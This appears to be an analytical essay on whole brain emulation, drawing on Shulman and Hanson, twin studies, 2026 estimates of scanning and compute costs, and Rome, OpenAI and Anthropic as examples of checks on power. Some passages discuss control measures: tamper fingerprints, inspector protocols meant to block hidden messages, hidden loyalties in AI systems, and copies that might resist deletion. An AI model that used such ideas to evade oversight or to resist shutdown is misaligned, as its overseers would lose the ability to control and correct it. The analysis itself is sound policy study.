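*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on whether Parfit's view makes death easier to accept. The study covered Americans, Indian Hindus, Bhutanese, lay Tibetans and members of Tibetan monasteries, whose Buddhist training teaches that no lasting self exists. The researchers asked 520 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how connected they would be to their future selves. Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead.

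In a partly overlapping sample, 95% of the monastics agreed that the absence of a lasting self was a reason not to fear death. Yet they feared death more than any other group, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite of both results.

None of the monastics would have left behind a copy with his memories, and having one might have made death easier to accept. Still, the study is a good reason not to choose templates by what they say about personal identity. Operators would learn more by telling a test copy that they were about to shut it down and watching its reaction, though that would be cruel.

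Willingness to be deleted could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would be terrified of such losses, but a superorganism could regard them as little different from the daily deletion of its members, and could replace the lost members once it had built new hardware.

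### Police officers and treaty inspectors

In Shulman's most ambitious example, a state makes billions of copies to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. These copies could prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal democratic constitution. The same procedure could equally well maintain a permanent totalitarian state. The outcome depends on which version of the emulated mind the operators save and what they test it for.

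Suppose a president orders 1,000 police officers to arrest the members of parliament, and each officer has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If the officers are instead copies of one person in the same circumstances, they all decide the same way, so the chance that all of them obey is 95%.

A police force of copies of the right person would be just as united in refusing, so it could be a formidable obstacle to a coup. But a president who controlled the saved state could keep restarting a test copy and rewording the order until the copy obeyed, and the copies who had refused could not warn anyone. Someone who stole the saved state could search in the same way for a lie that would fool every officer at once. Control of the saved state may therefore matter as much as the choice of whom to copy, which is a reason to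 divide it among several institutions.

Shulman's plan for verifying treaties divides control. Two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person, would send joint teams of inspectors to look for banned weapons or research. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could check for tampering. They would all see the same sensor data, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a coded message. The operators would regularly restore the inspectors to earlier saved states so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen.

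Hanson describes a similar device, a "safe" that holds two copies and lets out a single bit, yes or no. Police could use copies in the same way to search private files and report only violations of the law. A thousand such searches would release at most 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text. But a bit can reveal a lot if the question is well chosen, and neither scheme protects secrets if the hardware's owner can read the copies' memories.

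Shulman thinks such agreements could eventually unite rival superorganisms under a single world authority. That authority could stop a race in which emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware and owners make risky changes to their emulations' minds to keep up. It could also permanently impose bad values on everyone. Shulman therefore suggests carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations, in the hope that whatever takes over is benevolent.

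### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks most of the coordination Shulman wants is possible without shared values, through property rights, contracts and trade. A person can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay for itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another. Applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

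Hanson also expects shared values to be hard to maintain. Members of a team or firm tend to share values more than citizens of a nation do, and he sees the same pattern in nature, where an organism is more unified than a species. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that operators could keep unchanged while the rest of the mind learned. Nobody knows whether values can be separated this way. If they can't, the only sure way to restore a copy's old values is to restore its whole brain, which also erases whatever it learned at work.

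This would hold back innovation. If one copy became a good accountant and another a good engineer, there might be no way to merge what they had learned into a single mind. A copy that was acceptable at both jobs might be worse at each than the specialist. Hanson adds that evolution and culture have already made people good at being loyal to a team, so making them more loyal would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better, but not that this would extend to a whole civilization.

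These are good objections to Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would dominate an open market. They are less reassuring about a dictator, who might gladly accept unimaginative police officers if they were obedient, at least until a more inventive country threatened him. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, so if every police officer were a copy of the same person, the protection Hanson offers would depend on that person's character.

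Hanson himself thinks emulation would make strong central rulers more feasible, because rulers could run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves in sensitive posts. In *The Age of Em*, he calls all the copies of one original a clan. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He also expects clans to borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages as a group. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of the working day that end or retire before it is over. An em would see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember part of its own life.

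The clans would still be rivals. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and he expects shifting coalitions of clans to compete for influence in firms and cities. Favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now, and employers would need strict rules against it.

Members of the same clan could also grow apart. In a review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's prediction that copies who make a plan and then split up to carry it out will feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will see themselves more as different people. Hanson thinks clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and focus on the early memories their members share. This might keep a clan united, but it would also make its members less likely to point out one another's mistakes.

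Caplan thinks clans would not form. He expects emulations to be "robot-like" and to identify with their human owners' interests instead of with one another. If he is right, a thousand copies would be loyal to whoever owned them, and an owner choosing whom to copy would probably avoid anyone with a history of refusing orders.

### How copies would grow apart

Copies are identical only at the moment they start. If two copies ran at ten times human speed and spent a calendar year apart, each would have ten years of memories that the other lacked. If one had spent that time negotiating with foreign governments and the other inspecting prisons, they could come to disagree about whom to trust and which problems were urgent.

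Rivalry could start much sooner. Two copies might agree on every political question and still come into conflict because they wanted the same things for themselves. If the template was married, both would remember the wedding, but there would be only one spouse. If there was only enough hardware to run one of them, each might want to be the one who kept running.

People also tend to have a special concern for their own future. Before being copied, a person has no selfish reason to prefer one copy to the other, because both lie in that person's future. After the split, each copy has its own future and may come to think of the other as a close relative. Shulman therefore proposes acting before the split, when a person who cares equally about both copies has reason to agree to training that would make them care equally about each other.

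Someone might want the training for this reason, but it might not work. A copy who gave up an hour of computing time for another would remember the sacrifice but never experience the benefit, and resentment from everyday experiences like this could undermine the training. Regularly replacing copies would limit this resentment, but only among those who did not need long experience to do their jobs.

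### Evidence from twins

The closest comparison among living people is between identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and kept cooperating more consistently.

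Identical twins also seem better at predicting what the other will do. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 180 pairs of children aged 7 to 13, including 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. The children answered without negotiating, and identical twins gave matching answers more often than the other pairs.

*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), however, found no significant difference between identical and fraternal twins' performance when they worked for their co-twin. In the study, 883 twins aged about six and a half did a task for their own benefit and for their co-twin's.

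Self-sacrifice is closer to what Shulman's copies would have to accept. *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that asked 1,443 Spanish twins whether they would give their life to save their twin's, on a scale from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins of the same sex 7.44, a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was more than twice as large. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal ones to fight for their twin.

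The small gap suggests that most of a twin's devotion comes from something other than being nearly the same person. Tornero and colleagues also asked their questions by telephone, so respondents may have overstated their willingness to give up their lives.

It is hard to say whether copies would be more or less loyal to each other than twins are. Copies would start with the same memories and plans, which twins don't. But unlike new copies, twins have usually grown up together and learned to love each other as separate people. Copies might also have to share a spouse, which twins rarely do, and one might be deleted so that the other could start work. Twin studies therefore make some extra cooperation between copies plausible, but they don't support assuming that a copy would willingly die so that another could take over its job.

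### Shared errors

Even if copies stayed loyal, a thousand of them would not be worth a thousand advisers. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. If each person's error has a variance of σ², the variance of the group's average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For people whose errors are unrelated, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of people. The group is therefore worth as much as this many independent people:

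n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1,000 / 900.1, or about 1.1. The table shows the result for other groups.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If one copy's estimate of the cost of a dam was typically wrong by $10 million, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average of 1,000 copies' estimates would typically be wrong by about $9.5 million. The average for 1,000 equally accurate but independent people would typically be wrong by only about $0.3 million. The 0.9 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for emulations. It would presumably be highest for questions of character and political judgement, where copies would draw on the same upbringing and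 have the same blind spots.

The operators could lower the correlation between copies by giving them different evidence or letting them spend years in different jobs. In *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson considers what people might learn from their own copies' experiences, and notes that a copy can be too similar to teach you anything. But letting copies become different enough to correct one another would also give their values time to drift, which Shulman's proposal to replace copies regularly is meant to prevent.

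Using more templates would help without requiring the copies to drift. Suppose the 1,000 copies came from ten people, with 100 copies each, and errors had a correlation of 0.9 among copies of one person and 0.1 between copies of different people. The group would then be worth about 5.6 independent people, five times as many as 1,000 copies of one person. It would also be harder for a single lie or bribe to win over everyone.

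Loyalty makes shared errors harder to correct. In an ordinary ministry, a bad plan may fail because somebody sees the flaw, dislikes the minister or is willing to talk to a journalist. A ministry staffed by copies of the minister would have less infighting, but also fewer people likely to object. A copy auditing another copy's accounts might miss a mistake the other had made, and would have a motive to cover it up if it noticed. Hanson expects clan nepotism to make professional experts less reliable for similar reasons.

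### The ethics of testing and deleting copies

Shulman's argument requires only that emulations behave like people, whether or not they have mental states. But whether they are conscious matters a great deal to the ethics of his method, because each conscious copy in a staged test would be a person whom the operators deceive, possibly frighten and then delete. At eight hours each, the 3,000 trials in the earlier example would add up to about 2.7 years of experience. Deleting the copies would erase their memories of the tests but would not undo any suffering.

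Shulman also describes much larger experiments, in which developers test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the copies' software to mimic drugs and brain surgery. He expects a few of the software changes to make copies more productive but most to leave them impaired or mentally ill, which would be a serious crime if a company did it to living people.

The template's agreement to all of it is an incomplete defence, because each copy would have to live with that decision and might change its mind. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, expresses doubt that copies would accept their endings as calmly as Hanson expects, since each would be fully aware, with its own identity. The consent would also be suspect if developers had tried a million ways of training copies and kept the one that produced the most willing copies. Shulman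 suggests using such experiments to strengthen the motives that lead copies to accept deletion.

People who volunteer for medical research can normally withdraw at any time. Giving copies the same right would weaken Shulman's safeguard, because a copy whose values had drifted would be among the most likely to refuse deletion. The operators could instead retire the copy and keep it running slowly, which Hanson expects to be very cheap. A police force of 1,000 copies replaced every day would produce 365,000 retired officers a year, and somebody would have to keep paying for their computers.

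## Who could afford to scan and run a mind: a cost estimate from 2026

Shulman's armies of copies and Hanson's clans both need cheap computers, which the first emulations would probably not have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. Its author asked whether emulations could reduce the risks from AI and concluded that they probably could not. The same figures also give an idea of who could create an emulation, and what a government would have to control to stop them.

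The figures are rough. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed calculations, and some have mistakes. One gives the width of a millimetre-wide block of tissue after swelling as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. This error doesn't affect the main results, but several of them depend on techniques that nobody has tried.

### Scanning one brain in a year

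The scanning estimate is based on an experiment in which researchers expanded mouse brain tissue and imaged it under a standard laboratory microscope, covering 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in a year would take roughly 900,000 microscopes.

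A faster type of microscope collects data 56 times as quickly, which would reduce the number to 16,000, but its images aren't yet detailed enough to trace every connection. The estimate assumes that engineers could combine the speed of one microscope with the detail of the other. Zanichelli and colleagues also see this as the way forward, but note that nobody has attempted expansion microscopy at close to the scale of a human brain.

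Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and treat each with chemicals. Each block would take 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, enough work to occupy 1,000 to 2,000 people for a year. Including the people who build the microscopes, the project would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, about as many as a large factory employs. Finishing the scan in three months instead of a year would take about four times as many microscopes and technicians.

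At current prices, 16,000 of the faster microscopes would cost about $3–4 billion. Storing the images for a year would add about $2.4 billion, even after compressing them a hundredfold.

Electron microscopes would be far more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a ten-year scan would need about 30,000 of them. The LessWrong estimate is 19,000, at a total cost of around $100 billion. It is based on the claim that 20 electron microscopes took four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail. Schons describes a similar figure, 20 microscopes running for five years, as a projection from a 2023 Wellcome Trust report.

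Schons also puts the first human connectome at about $100 billion, scaling up from the expected cost of a mouse's, and each later one at tens of billions. These figures assume today's equipment prices, so Schons's lower estimate for a complete emulation in the 2040s, tens of billions of dollars, depends on prices falling first.

The $3–4 billion also leaves out proofreading. In the largest human sample, people spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Google's PATHFINDER software has made this work 84 times faster on high-quality images. If it did as well on a human brain, the work would take about 3.6 billion hours. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, that would cost $36 billion. The LessWrong author expects advanced AI to do the job for almost nothing,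 which is reasonable if such AI exists, but less so in a world that has halted AI development.

Researchers would also have to learn how neurons change with experience. The LessWrong estimate for this is $100 million if a million measurements are enough and $5–10 billion if they need 100 million. They would probably have to do most of this work only once, so the second group to emulate someone could spend much less than the first.

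### Running one emulation

The H100 is a processor made by Nvidia for AI data centres, with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second. One recent Google chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is convenient for comparing companies, but Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* notes that it does not perfectly reflect real performance. That matters here because an emulation would probably run out of memory before processing power.

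A model that updated all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 200,000 H100s. Most of this work would be wasted, since a typical neuron fires only about once a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would reduce the computing 10 to 50 times. But the chips would still have to hold every synapse in memory, so the number needed is

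chips = synapses × bytes per synapse / memory per chip.

At 32 bytes per synapse, enough to let the emulation learn, 170 trillion synapses would fill 170 trillion × 32 / 80 billion = 68,000 chips with 80 billion bytes of memory each. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 40,000. The author reaches lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses.

| Synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
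|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 million gigabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Some (central estimate) | 2 million gigabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 million gigabytes | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after such deletions, or whether the person keeps the same character. Selectors might spend years finding an unusually honest person to scan, and engineers might then delete part of what made that person honest to save money.

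These estimates assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Running one emulation would cost about $350 million a year on the central estimate. Testing a copy's reliability over 3,000 eight-hour shifts at human speed would cost $960 million.

Higher speeds would make each hour of experience cheaper, up to a point. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each chip updates about 4.3 million neurons per step, which takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves some time to exchange signals with other chips. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the update.

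Even five times human speed is ambitious. The Fudan University simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. Engineers would have to run a more detailed model several hundred times faster than that.

### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging speed in expanded tissue | 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours | Measured in mice |
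| Gain from faster microscopes | 56 times | Measured, but at too low a resolution |
| Handling time per block | 1.5–2.5 hours | Assumed |
| Synapses in a human brain | 170 trillion | Estimated from tissue samples |
| Average firing rate | About one per second | Rough measurements |
| Memory per synapse | 32 bytes before savings | Assumed |
| Effect of deleting weak synapses | Harmless | Assumed |
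| Rental price of an H100 | $2 an hour | Market price |
| World stock of chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | Forecast |

The synapse count used in this estimate could be much too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) alone, and a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. At 1,000 trillion, one emulation would need about 120,000 chips and cost about $240,000 an hour.

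Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about hardware. They think a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they wrote, could run a moderately detailed model of a human brain, though one that could not form new memories. The LessWrong author objects that they used the cluster's peak speed, which depends on circuits that are designed for AI calculations and that a brain model cannot use. Schons's figure of 20,000 chips matches the central LessWrong estimate, but mostly by coincidence, because Schons assumed the simplest possible neurons.

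All these estimates assume that neurons and synapses are the right level of detail. A 2008 roadmap that Zanichelli and colleagues cite put the requirement between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. Nobody could afford to run an emulation near the top of that range.

### Who has enough chips

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If each emulation needs 20,000, the 2026 total could run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else, or 20 with 1% of the chips.

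The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, compared with the forecast's 18 million for the end of 2025. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it tripled again in 2026, there would be enough chips for about 3,000 emulations.

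Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows these figures divided by 20,000.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Emulations it could run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 79 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 50 |
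| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 31 |

Chinese companies together had about 1.16 million chips, enough for 58 emulations, according to *Weekly*, a post in a newsletter about chips. Any of these developers could run a small council of emulations, but none could run 1,000 copies, which would take 20 million chips and cost $350 billion a year. A billion copies, the scale Shulman imagined, would need 20 trillion chips.

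The cost of scanning further limits who could emulate a mind. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a company of that size could pay for a $4 billion scan out of its own budget. Only a very large company, the United States, China or a group of rich countries could realistically pay for a $100 billion scan. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, describes a possible coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory. A coalition would at least give several parties a say in whose brain to scan, but if scanning becomes cheap enough for one company, its chief executive could decide alone.

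### What a government could control

Scanning would be the easiest stage to notice. Manufacturers produce only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so an order for 16,000 would stand out. Expertise is scarce too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. But controlling microscopes would not stop anyone from copying an existing scan.

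The finished wiring diagram would take up about 2 million gigabytes, which would fit on roughly 100 large hard drives. Storing it for a month at ordinary cloud prices would cost about as much as running the emulation for an hour. Guards would also have to protect the original images, because a thief could use them to rebuild the file.

A stolen file is of little use without chips, so data centres are another point of control. According to Epoch AI, five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. If either ran an emulation, it would hold the file, but the company that owned the chips could shut them down. Having separate organizations control the file and the chips would make it harder for one of them to misuse an emulation, provided the two did not collude.

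The high cost leaves few possible operators, which makes them easier to watch, but it would still be hard to tell what they were running. OpenAI's chips used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025, so an emulation would need roughly 22 megawatts, little more than 1% of the company's total. A developer could hide that among its ordinary work unless inspectors could see what each group of chips was doing.

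Whoever operates the emulation can also pause, copy or edit it. Editing is particularly worrying because an engineer could undo the selectors' work by making the emulation of an honest person more obedient after they had approved it. An independent body could detect tampering by keeping a digital fingerprint of the approved file and checking that every new copy matched it before it started. The check would be less useful once a copy was running, because an emulation's memory changes legitimately as it learns.

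### Who would own the file

No country appears to have a law on who owns an emulation. Courts would probably start by treating the file as property or data, because the law mainly recognizes living humans and organizations as persons. When the scanned person died, their heirs would inherit their money, and the emulation would get nothing unless someone had set up a trust for its upkeep.

A court might look to disputes over human tissue. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells his doctor had taken and used to develop a commercial cell line. Moore could still sue the doctor for not telling him about his interest in the cells. If courts treated brain scans the same way, a company that had obtained proper consent might be free to do almost anything with the file. European data protection law would not help much, because its main regulation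 does not cover the dead.

An emulation could argue that it is a person and that nobody can own it, since slavery is illegal. Idaho and Utah have laws against recognizing artificial intelligence as a legal person, so a court there would first have to decide whether a copied human mind counts as AI. Even an emulation that won its freedom would need $40,000 an hour to run, and without that money it would still depend on whoever was willing to pay.

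Legal personhood would protect emulations from abusive owners, but it could also remove one check on dangerous emulations, the owner's right to switch them off. A law could reduce this conflict by protecting emulations from deletion while letting courts pause them.

### Three routes to a coup

Owning an emulation would matter most if it helped the owner take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could replace much of the human cooperation that would-be dictators have always needed.

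Their first concern is a workforce loyal to one leader. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed only the head of government, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Copies of a devoted follower could play the same role, but at $350 million a year each, a leader could afford only a few. They would be most useful in senior posts, perhaps supervising much cheaper AI systems.

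The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve everyone but secretly serves whoever tampered with it. An emulation could have a hidden loyalty even if nobody edits the file, because the template might already be loyal to a party, a company or a foreign state. Auditors could test copies for such loyalties and investigate the template's past, which an AI system does not have.

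The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as planning or cyberattacks, that rivals cannot match. The first organization to emulate someone would have a monopoly for a while, but an emulation that thinks like a talented person at five times normal speed would give it little advantage over a government with thousands of talented employees. Exclusive access to advanced AI would be far more dangerous.

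Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to powerful systems. Both measures would work for emulations, though shared access would also give more people a chance to steal an emulation's file.

### When the price would stop mattering

Nobody who only wanted work done would choose an emulation over AI. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI system can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. If an emulation running at human speed took three hours to write the same memo, it would cost $120,000.

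That could change if governments halted AI, but the LessWrong author puts the chance of a halt in which emulations would be useful at only about 1%. If a halt left millions of chips idle, emulations could become much cheaper to run. If it banned large clusters of chips, it would also rule out emulations unless governments made an exception, and whoever received it would have a monopoly.

Cost would also be less of an obstacle for someone who wanted one particular mind. A ruler who hoped to govern forever might gladly spend $350 million a year, a small sum for most states.

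The price could fall sharply. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. About 15 H100s could do that for $30 an hour, less than many professionals charge. But 15 chips have less than a thousandth of the memory in the central estimate, so engineers would probably have to train a much smaller network to imitate the emulation. The LessWrong author doubts that such a network would stay faithful to the person over months or years, and by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it might be only a simulation.

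Without such a shortcut, costs would probably fall more slowly than progress in AI chips suggests. Between 2004 and 2024, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,000-fold, but their memory grew only 540-fold.

If a shortcut did work, controls designed for clusters of 20,000 chips would fail, because an emulation would need only 15 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers. Anyone who had kept a brain file from the years when emulation was expensive could then run it almost unnoticed.

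## Checks on a few powerful people: Rome, OpenAI and Anthropic

Controls on chips and brain files are useful only if the people in charge of the controls can enforce them against someone powerful. The Roman Republic, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a few people unusual power and tried to ensure that someone could take it away. Rome's arrangement worked for about 300 years before it failed. OpenAI's failed within a week of being used, and Anthropic's has not yet been tested in an open conflict.

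### Rome's six-month dictators

In an emergency, the Romans could appoint a dictator, one man who commanded the state for up to six months. According to tradition, the first dictator took office around 500 BC, and the last one under the old rules took office in 202 BC. In between, the Romans named a dictator at least 70 times.

One of the two consuls, Rome's annually elected heads of government, had to name the dictator after the Senate advised them that Rome needed one. By custom, he did so at night and in silence. The dictator received a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding elections, and Romans expected him to resign when he finished it. Cincinnatus supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Historians doubt the details because Livy, who tells the story, wrote more than 400 years later.

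Livy also describes a dictator who tried to exceed his task. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius took office to hammer a nail into the temple of Jupiter, a ritual meant to end a plague, but he began raising an army. The tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them, all opposed him, and he resigned.

Ancient writers record no dictator of this period who refused to leave. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test copies, 70 terms without a refusal would put the true rate below about 4%, compared with the 17% of modern presidents who succeeded in overstaying. That limit is probably too low, since some of the early dictators may be legendary. The dictators also had good reasons to leave. The consuls stayed in office and could take over again, the Senate controlled public money, and the soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home at the end of the season.

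After 202 BC, Rome's wars were too long and too far away for a commander who served only six months. Generals kept their armies for years, and many soldiers came to depend on them for loot and land. When the consul Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, according to the historian Appian, but the soldiers followed him. He took the city again in 82 BC after a civil war in which both consuls died. A senator then proposed a law that made Sulla dictator with no time limit, and the assembly passed it while his army controlled Rome. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

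Sulla gave up the dictatorship within about three years, though nobody could have forced him to. Julius Caesar reportedly said this proved Sulla did not know his political ABC. After winning power in another civil war, Caesar became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then for ten years, and in early 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him that March. Mark Antony had the office abolished, but Caesar's heir, Augustus, still came to rule alone without the title.

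### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 its non-profit board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

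The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. Four of the six directors voted to do so, and he lost his job at once. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, had no vote and learned of the decision only just beforehand. But the directors could not control how others responded. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact.

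The directors could have refused to give in, and let the employees leave. That would probably not have restrained Altman, who could have continued the same work with the same people at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

It is less clear what the episode implies about dangerous technology. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and did not find that safety concerns had prompted it. Employees might have sided with the board if it had given them evidence of a serious danger. The directors explained very little, so staff could easily conclude that the board had acted without good reason.

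In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

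This agreement adds an outside official with an interest in whether OpenAI keeps its promises, which the board lacked in 2023. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have given out grants. But many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Partial exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

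The foundation's stake also gives it wealth, but the value of that stake depends on the company the foundation is supposed to restrain. Nothing in the agreement prevents employees from threatening to leave again.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic and divided control differently. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

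| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
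| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust has five seats and appoints four of the board's seven members. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A majority of the founders decides how to use Class F. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

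The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed "for cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. The report also mentions successors, so the share could outlast some of the original seven. When the share disappears, directors will start serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* compares these staggered terms to the US Senate's.

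The trust's share has no end date, but the trust's powers can be amended. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure is very difficult because several groups have to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to another holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose if that happened.

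### Whether the trust could stop a release

If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could stop the release only indirectly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

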